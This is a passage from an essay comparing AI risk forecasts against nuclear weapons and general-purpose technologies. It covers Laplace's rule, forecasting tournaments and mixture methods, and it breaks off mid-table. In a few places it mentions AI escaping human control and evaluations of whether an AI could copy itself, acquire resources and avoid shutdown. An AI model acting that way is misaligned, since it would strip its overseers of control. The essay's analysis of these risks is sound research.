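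Estimates are much further apart on extinction. The 2008 experts put the chance at 0.011% a year, which implies that about one in 35 of the wars that kill a million people would end humanity. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, but the existential risk (extinction or an equally permanent disaster) at around 0.01%. That implies a chance of between one in 2,000 and one in 5,000 that a nuclear war would cause such a disaster. People who agree on the chance of nuclear war could therefore still differ about a hundredfold on the chance that it kills everyone.

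### Near misses

The record contains no nuclear war but many false alarms and accidents. In 1960, American early-warning systems reported with "99.9% certainty" that the Soviet Union had launched missiles, and officers eventually worked out that the equipment had detected the rising moon. In 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One fell without a working parachute and went through three of its four arming steps. A declassified report on the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

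Some researchers think such incidents contain more information than the count of wars alone. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how often false alarms could have led to an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rethink Priorities reports their median as 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The top of the interval is 350 times the bottom because none of the alarms led to a launch, so they had to estimate how likely each one was to do so.

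Treating each near miss as a trial leaves the rule of succession's estimate of the yearly risk at about 1.2%. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list eighteen close calls caused by accidents. None led to war, so the rule gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the next one will. Eighteen in 73 years is about one every four years, which makes the yearly risk about 1.2%. For a long record without events, the rule always gives a rate of roughly one event per length of the record, whatever the forecaster counts as a trial.

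Evidence about how close each incident came to nuclear war could change the estimate. Rethink Priorities notes that in accounts of false alarms, officers usually find no other sign of an attack and identify the fault. This may mean that the checks work, but the organisation calls it very weak evidence, and governments may still be keeping the worst recent cases secret. Goldsboro is more worrying in one respect, because only one safeguard was left, but an accidental explosion on American soil would still have fallen short of war. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not have changed their forecast of nuclear catastrophe after an accidental detonation. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 is harder to discount, because so much depended on his judgment.

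I would not add much to the estimate for near misses, or take much off.

### Deterrence and control

The rule assumes that the risk is the same in every trial, but the risk of nuclear attack changed early in the record. When the United States bombed Japan, no other country had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate with them. Since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, a leader considering a nuclear attack has usually had to weigh the risk of retaliation. Governments also built a system of treaties, inspections and export controls. The 81 years without a nuclear attack therefore reflect the risk under deterrence and international control, and a forecaster who applies the 1.2% to AI is assuming that AI will have protections that work about as well.

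In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that six policies, including a crisis communications network and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, would together halve it.

One could count only the years most like the present, such as those since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. That leaves 35 quiet years and raises the estimated chance of nuclear use by 2100 from 47% to 67%. The estimate rises even if the world became safer after 1991, because the rule is applied to fewer quiet years.

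### What war deaths add

Wars in general supply many more cases. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the early 20th century that the frequency of wars falls as a power of their severity, and *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* takes this to imply that rare, catastrophic wars do not differ statistically from common, smaller ones. If so, a war that had already killed 50 million people would have a 1 in 16 chance of killing more than 800 million with a Pareto exponent of 1, and a 1 in 4 chance with an exponent of 0.5, though no past war has come near that size. Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), studied conflicts over the past two thousand years and found that the time since the last extreme conflict does not affect the chance of another. They also found no decline in the risk. Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion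 in 2018 from wars between states from 1823 to 2003, calculating that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Even if wars on the scale of the world wars struck at random once a century on average, with no change in the risk, a gap of at least 81 years would follow 44% of them. The nuclear era alone is therefore too short to show whether deterrence has made the world safer or the world has been moderately lucky.

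### Twenty-four general-purpose technologies

The usual list of general-purpose technologies comes from the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, in which the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24. The list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship, railways, electricity and the computer. None of them caused human extinction. If each technology counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/26 chance, or about 3.8%, that the next one will.

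If each technology had a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance that none of the 24 did so would be (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 11.7%, which is the 95% upper bound on the risk per technology.

The record of general-purpose technologies gives a 3.8% chance of extinction, which is higher than the nuclear record gives, even though nuclear weapons are the more frightening precedent. At the 2008 experts' odds of one in 35, the 47% chance of nuclear use implies about a 1.3% chance of extinction by 2100. The difference comes mostly from the length of the records, since Laplace's estimate cannot fall below 1/26 with only 24 trials, however harmless the technologies were.

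Which technologies belong on the list is a matter of judgment. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, identify general-purpose technologies by six characteristics, such as having no close substitutes and starting out crude. They accept that some cases will fall just outside any boundary. They say the electronic computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990. They also describe a group of scholars who recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electrification and, less certainly, information technology. With three trials the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. That is five times the estimate from the longer list, but a stricter definition is no reason to think AI is more dangerous.

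Some of the trials are also unfinished. A future engineered pandemic, for example, would count against biotechnology. Leaving out biotechnology and nanotechnology, whose effects have barely begun, gives 1/24, or 4.2%.

### Changing the unit and the outcome

Suppose each year in which people use a technology counts as one trial. The 24 technologies then give roughly 50,000 trials, more than half of them from farming and metal smelting. On this count, one more technology has about a one in 50,000 chance of causing extinction in its first year. Its chance of doing so through 2100 is about 0.15%, a twenty-sixth of the original figure.

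Counting all of those years as evidence is hard to defend. A thousand years of growing wheat is weak evidence of what a self-copying computer program might do. The 14 technologies that arrived with the Industrial Revolution or later have only about 1,700 years of use combined, and counting only those years raises the chance through 2100 back to 4.2%. The years also overlap, since a year in which 24 technologies are in use is counted 24 times but is only one year of human survival.

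The result varies even more for a less extreme outcome, an event that kills at least a million people. If the world wars are attributed to the technologies that supplied them, nine of the 24 arguably qualify, including the factory system, railways, the combustion engine, aircraft and mass production. The rule then gives 10/26, or 38%, for the next technology. But this counts the same two wars nine times. Attributing them only to the factory system gives 2/26, or 7.7%.

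Another way is to treat industrialisation as one technology and count years. James Watt's first commercial engines began operating 250 years ago. With two world wars in that time, the chance of another such war is 3/252, or 1.2%, in the next year and about 54% by 2100. These figures are close to the nuclear record's estimates for the use of a bomb. Other wars of the period also killed more than a million people, and including them would raise the estimates. A forecaster who thinks factories made the wars deadlier but doubts that they caused them would attribute only part of this risk to industrialisation.

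Three-masted ships, which are on the list, made the Columbian Exchange possible. By some estimates, the epidemics, wars and famines of the century after 1492 killed about a tenth of the people then alive, which would meet even the threshold of 10% of humanity.

### Survivors cannot see an extinction

If each general-purpose technology had a 1% chance of ending humanity, all 24 would pass safely 79% of the time, compared with 8% of the time if the chance were 10%. Ordinarily, 24 safe passages would therefore favour the lower value by about ten to one. But humanity must have survived for anyone to check the record, so they will find 24 safe passages whichever value is true. On this argument, the record is no evidence about extinction, and Laplace's estimate returns to 50%, its value before the first trial.

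One reply is that if *p* were high, there would probably be nobody here now, so our survival is evidence that *p* is low, which would restore the ten-to-one ratio. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. Whatever one thinks of that argument, the 50% figure is a reason to reject the uniform prior, because hardly anyone believes that each new technology has an even chance of ending humanity.

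The objection also matters mainly for extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave the other 90% to write about it. At the 2008 experts' odds, about 34 in 35 nuclear wars that killed a million people would leave survivors, so selection barely affects the 47% figure. The 3.8% figure for extinction, however, needs support from something other than the list. Astronomers have such support for asteroids because they can count craters on the Moon, where no observers had to survive the impacts, but technology has no comparable record.

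### Numbers that depend on the assumptions

A more general complaint is that the records contain no case of the outcome in question, so the forecaster's own choices produce the answer. The results vary a great deal with those choices:

| Record | One trial | Quiet trials | Outcome | Prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Year since 1945 | 81 of 81 | Use in war | Uniform | 47% by 2100 |
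| Nuclear weapons | Year since 1945 | 81 of 81 | Use in war | Jeffreys | 28% by 2100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Year since 1991 | 35 of 35 | Use in war | Uniform | 67% by 2100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Year, including 1945 | 81 of 82 | Use in war | Uniform | 72% by 2100 |
| General-purpose technologies | Technology | 24 of 24 | Extinction | Uniform | 3.8% for the next one |
| General-purpose technologies | Technology | 24 of 24 | Extinction | Jeffreys | 2% for the next one |
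| General-purpose technologies, short list | Technology | 3 of 3 | Extinction | Uniform | 20% for the next one |
| General-purpose technologies | Year of use | About 50,000 | Extinction | Uniform | 0.15% by 2100 |
| General-purpose technologies | Technology | 15 of 24 | Helping to kill a million people | Uniform | 38% for the next one |

The nuclear figures are within a factor of three of one another, while the extinction figures range from 0.15% to 20%. The length of the record explains much of this difference in spread. After one year without the event, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance that it happens the next year if the forecaster counts in years, and 50% if the forecaster counts in days. After 81 such years, counting in days instead of years raises the chance of the event by 2100 only from 47.4% to 47.7%.

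*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says the rule overestimates the probability of events that have never happened because it gives them a 50% chance on the first trial. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* says the rule does especially badly when there is reason to expect a long wait and the record is short. AI is such a case, and applying the rule to the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release would give about a 17% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next year.

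Forecasters can do better by replacing the 50% chance that Laplace's rule gives the first trial. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated when researchers might develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He found severe problems with Laplace's rule and replaced it with a family of rules that take four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the date on which trials begin, the definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of *f*, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(1/*f* + *n*). Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule.

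For nuclear weapons, if the chance of catastrophe in the first year was one in 300, the 81-year record lowers the yearly estimate by about a fifth, to 1/381, or 0.26%, for the next year. The chance by 2100 is 16%. For general-purpose technologies, a first-trial chance of one in 1,000 falls only to one in 1,024 after 24 safe technologies, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what the forecaster assumed.

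Davidson suggests choosing the first-trial chance from common sense and relevant reference classes. This is sensible, but a forecaster who uses the 24 technologies to estimate extinction risk then needs another reference class to start from. The complaint is therefore largely right about extinction, but it is weaker for the use of nuclear weapons, where any first-trial chance that isn't extremely low leaves a substantial risk by 2100.

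### Whether any class is usable

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because it would be "an event like no other". An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and changing the dataset might change the estimate by 20%. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

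They contrast this with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. There is no equivalent theory for AI, so they regard forecasts of extinction as guesses. A forecaster's good record on other questions helps little. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better.

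They concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that they object to using these forecasts in public policy, not to forecasting as such. The concession matters because a forecaster can often break a risk into steps, some of which have a record. For a nuclear catastrophe, a forecaster can use 81 years of history to estimate the chance of use, but must rely mostly on opinion for the chance of escalation. For AI, there are past cases of terrorists seeking biological weapons and of hackers breaking into infrastructure, but none of a superintelligent system escaping human control. The essay is therefore more persuasive about loss of control than about misuse, though even a misuse estimate can be no more reliable than its least reliable step.

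Williams and colleagues defend giving numbers anyway. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times higher than an estimate Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. Both points seem right. Numbers at least let two people find out that they disagree, provided they also explain where their numbers came from.

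A reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the essay's own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would probably make things worse, as the essay claims. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that does not make the risk small. If no reference class can support a high estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, the history of electricity can't show that the risk is low.

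## How forecasters' comparisons relate to their estimates of AI risk

Many forecasters have estimated the risk from AI, although there is no agreed reference class for it. If their comparisons shaped their estimates, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons should give higher estimates than people who compare it to electricity. The main surveys cover the estimates well but the comparisons less thoroughly, so they allow only a partial test of this.

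### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered both AI and nuclear weapons. Slightly more than half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or threats to humanity in general. They first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It also paid for persuasive written reasons.

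The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humans died within five years, and as extinction if the population fell below 5,000. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. They come from a post on AI by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, and from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. About 30 AI specialists provided the expert estimates for AI.

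| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, while experts thought AI was more likely to cause one. But both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates implies that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. For experts, the shares were 25% and 7%. These ratios are approximate because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another.

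The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A likely reason is that some risks have a longer record than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander noted that people forecasting plagues have centuries of data. The nuclear record is much shorter, and participants were unsure how to derive a base rate from it, but AI has no record of catastrophe.

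Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can't explain why someone is also more worried about pandemics, so part of the disagreement probably comes from a more general attitude to danger or to forecasting.

Recruitment may also have mattered. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks.

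### The reasons forecasters gave

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. Some forecasters used base rates to support low estimates. One team argued that killing 10% of humanity was very unlikely, given the base rate and how difficult it would be. Others noted that predictions about AI had repeatedly failed to come true on time. Those with higher estimates pointed to recent progress, and some extrapolated from 78 years of growth in data processing. One forecaster warned that people tend to underestimate defence when they have no base rate.

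Few of the arguments that the institute quotes use an earlier technology as a precedent. Nuclear weapons come up mostly as a means of killing. Some forecasters feared that armed forces would build AI into their planning and that this would lead to nuclear war, while others thought nobody would let an AI system control nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how much access AI would have to these weapons, and a forecaster can worry about that without thinking that AI resembles them.

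Several participants compared humans with animals instead. One worried that a far superior AI might regard people as ants. One team thought that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These comparisons are about how a more capable species treats a less capable one, so they don't belong in a reference class with either nuclear weapons or electricity, and they don't supply a usable base rate for AI.

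### Roots of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the same question, to try to find out why the two sides disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with a summary in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

The 22 participants came from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The experts spent a median of 31 hours on the project and the superforecasters 80, reading new material and discussing it with people on the other side, but neither the concerned nor the sceptical group moved substantially towards the other.

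Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

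In Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Dylan Matthews reasoned that the two sides' disagreement did not come from having read different things, since weeks of shared reading and argument would then have changed their views more. This inference is sensible for these 22 people, but the institute chose them because they disagreed, and people with less settled opinions might respond differently.

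The study identified disagreements about the long-term future of AI and a more basic one about the burden of proof. Someone who puts the burden on those predicting disaster will start with a risk estimate near zero and raise it only on strong evidence, while someone who puts it on those building systems more capable than people will start much higher. Paul Ohm praised the phrase "normal technology" for putting the burden on people who think AI is exceptional. A forecaster might therefore compare AI to electricity because of a prior view about where the burden of proof lies.

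The gap between the groups narrowed over longer periods. One group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within a thousand years at 40%, and the other put it at 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was about whether such harm would come this century.

### AI on the technological Richter scale

The institute now asks forecasters directly how AI will compare with earlier technologies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is one of the paper's authors.

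One LEAP question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans at level 10.

In mid-2025, the median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be at level 8. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that experts also gave a 32% chance of level 9 or higher, and a 15% chance that AI would matter no more than the video recorder. The institute repeated the question between April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10, and that superforecasters gave almost the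 same figures.

Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The most common top choice among superforecasters changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

On this evidence, electricity is the panel's favourite comparison, though a substantial minority thinks it understates AI. But the scale ranks technologies only by the size of their effects, so an expert who chooses level 8 might expect AI to be as beneficial as electricity, or equally important and much more dangerous. The upper levels are even less informative about harm, since agriculture and the rise of humans are not weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*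 reports that the panel's 2026 forecasts for rapid AI progress also include large benefits, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

The shift between 2025 and 2026 is more useful for understanding how people choose comparisons. AI systems improved a great deal in those nine months, while the historical evidence about electricity stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that forecasters raised their expectations of AI and then picked a bigger comparison to match.

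### The role of expected speed

A forecaster who expects rapid progress may choose a more dramatic comparison and also give a higher estimate of risk. LEAP gathered evidence on the link between progress and risk estimates in May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning more than 10% of people dying within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if AI by then could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

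Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert expected smaller disasters, estimating a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050.

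Some respondents attributed most catastrophic risk to AI because they thought it was becoming involved in every kind of catastrophe, including war and disease. Their reason for a high estimate was AI's breadth, the defining feature of a general-purpose technology. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and attributed a smaller share of the risk to AI. A forecaster can therefore classify AI as a general-purpose technology and still estimate a high risk.

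However, differences in how fast forecasters expect AI to progress can't account for their widest disagreements. If two forecasters accepted the panel's figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, their estimates would differ by at most a factor of five, even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The estimates of the groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170, though on a broader outcome.

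The 2022 tournament gives a similar result. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption, so most of the gap remained. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' figure was 3% and the experts' was 7%.

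On these medians, superforecasters placed two-thirds of the risk from such AI after 2100, while experts placed only a seventh of it there. This is what one would expect if superforecasters thought the consequences of powerful AI would take generations to arrive, as those of earlier technologies did. But it doesn't show that they reached this view by thinking about earlier technologies, and the expert figures come from only 23 people.

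LEAP's latest timelines are fairly long. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

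### How earlier forecasts have turned out

By the time the institute checked the tournament's early results, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had done so by more. On three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. These results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

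The institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the experts' short-run successes don't show that they are right about catastrophe. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

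The success of the no-change rule partly supports people who expect the future to resemble the past. But many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, and someone in 1944 who used the rule to predict another year without nuclear weapons would also have scored well. Expecting little change failed most clearly for AI progress.

More recent forecasts may have the same problem. In spring 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported that the best model could complete tasks that take humans 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median LEAP expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

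The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82%. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 3%, a quarter of the median for all the experts, but that group had only five people. The institute also warned that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may be good at predicting one another without being right about AI.

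### Nuclear war as a measure of severity

People also use nuclear war as a measure of how bad an AI catastrophe could be. In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asking whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents in their main group, 36% agreed. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted milder wording.

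In the same survey, 73% of respondents agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. More than a third of respondents must therefore have accepted the industrial comparison but not the nuclear one. Respondents could accept both, and between 9% and 36% did, though the share was probably well above 9%.

The 36% is a share of researchers, not an estimate of risk, since "plausible" could mean a chance of 1% or 30%. The question compares the damage from AI with the damage from nuclear war, but doesn't cover whether AI would cause that damage in the way a weapon does. The researchers answered before the release of ChatGPT, and their views may have changed.

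In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from AI that does not share human values. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves billions alive, so his figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction. However, he rated the risk from AI a hundred times as high as the risk from nuclear war, whereas superforecasters rated it about five times as high.

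In a 2020 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord described his figure for AI as roughly a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a one in five chance of not surviving the transition with control of our future. His book supports the second number by observing that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence. Neither number comes from the history of any weapon. A forecaster who accepted this reasoning would give a high estimate without thinking that AI is like nuclear weapons, and could also expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did.

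### Separating cause from effect

The evidence so far is correlational. Nobody assigned these forecasters a comparison at random, so the comparison might shape the estimate, or forecasters might choose a comparison to defend an estimate they already hold. Other factors might also influence both, such as how quickly they expect AI to advance, how much they trust institutions or how fragile they think civilisation is.

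The best evidence of a shared cause is that risk estimates are linked across unrelated dangers. The rise in LEAP's ratings suggests that comparisons often follow expectations about AI. Neither finding rules out that the comparison itself affects estimates of AI risk, especially among people who have never thought about the question.

The institute asked LEAP panellists to rank AI against earlier technologies in a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, and opened its survey on catastrophic risk eight days later. It could match each person's answers in the data it already has to see whether those who chose higher levels on the scale also gave higher risk estimates, though this wouldn't show why.

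An experiment could test whether comparing AI to a particular technology changes people's risk estimates. Researchers would give everyone the same description of current AI, then randomly assign them to read an equally long history of nuclear weapons, electricity or an unrelated subject. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. To test the opposite direction, researchers could show participants a high or a low risk forecast and ask which technology AI most resembles. To test the effect of the expected speed of AI progress, they could randomly assign participants a slow or a rapid scenario and ask for both the risk estimate and the comparison.

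Such an experiment would need about 180 people in each group to detect a doubling of the estimates, if estimates typically differ by a factor of ten from the group's average. LEAP's 339 experts would be nearly enough for two groups. The wording would also need care, because its effect could easily hide any effect of the comparison. When the institute surveyed members of the public alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% for people answering in percentages and one in 15 million for people answering in odds, with different example probabilities for each format.

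An older experiment suggests that comparisons can influence judgment without people noticing. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a description of an invented international crisis, with incidental details that recalled either the Second World War (refugees fleeing in boxcars) or the Vietnam War (refugees fleeing in small boats). Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist response, even though they didn't rate the crisis as more similar to that war. But they were choosing a policy rather than estimating a risk, and they had no earlier opinion about the crisis. Forecasters who have argued about AI for years would probably change their estimates much less.

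## Estimating risk when the right comparison is uncertain

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or electricity can use the mixture method. This method estimates the risk under each comparison and averages the results, giving more weight to the comparison that seems more likely to be right.

### How the mixture method works

The weight on a class is the probability that AI will turn out like its members in the ways that matter for catastrophe, and the weights add up to 1. If the classes have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and imply chances of catastrophe *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the overall chance is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

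Suppose a forecaster puts 20% weight on a weapon-like class with a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, again meaning an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, and 80% on a general-purpose class with a 0.5% chance. The weapon-like class contributes 0.2 × 10%, or 2 percentage points, and the general-purpose class contributes 0.8 × 0.5%, or 0.4 points, for a total of 2.4%. About five-sixths of the total comes from the class the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. These inputs are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever one class is much more dangerous than the other.

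Suppose the forecaster spends a year studying electrification and lowers the risk estimate for general-purpose technologies from 0.5% to 0.25%. The total falls only to 2.2%, and even an estimate of zero would leave it at 2%. Raising the weight on the weapon-like class from 20% to 40% would bring the total to 4.3%, while keeping the weight at 20% and halving that class's risk would bring it to 1.4%. The forecaster would have done better to spend the year studying whether AI belongs with weapons. Studying electrification would matter more if it showed that the supposedly safe class is not safe, perhaps because factories supplied wars. If general-purpose technologies had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 6%.

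The formula treats the classes as alternatives, although a technology can be both general-purpose and a weapon. If AI could cause a catastrophe in either way independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.995, or about 10.5%, which is nearly the sum of the two separate chances. The forecaster can avoid this problem by counting any technology that is both as weapon-like and limiting the other class to general-purpose technologies that are not weapons.

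Some forecasters combine several people's guesses with a geometric average, which here would give about 0.9%. A geometric average can be sensible for pooling opinions, but it is a mistake when the forecaster is unsure which of two situations is real, because a 20% chance of facing a 10% risk already makes the total risk at least 2%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same arithmetic to show how far off a risk estimate can be when the argument behind it might be flawed. Suppose a report estimates the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic.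 They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

The same reasoning applies to electricity. Someone might infer from its history that AI has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the comparison misleads, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, the estimate rises to about 0.5%, roughly fifty times higher. Doubt matters much less to someone who starts at 10%. If that person's argument also had a 10% chance of being wrong, with a 1% risk in that case, the estimate would fall only to 9.1%. Ord and colleagues also find that doubt pushes very low estimates up and very high ones down, and that it has a large effect only at the extremes.

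A second argument for low risk helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being flawed would both be flawed only 1% of the time. But each argument has to be enough by itself to show that the risk is low, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow diffusion is not enough to protect against misuse.

### Why the heavier tail dominates

The effect is stronger when some classes have heavier tails than others. Suppose the sizes of AI disasters follow a Pareto distribution, so that the chance of one exceeding *k* times the minimum size is *k*^−α. The forecaster puts 10% weight on α = 0.5 and 90% on α = 1.5, which gives a much thinner tail.

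| Size, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance from exponent 0.5 | Chance from exponent 1.5 | Share from exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
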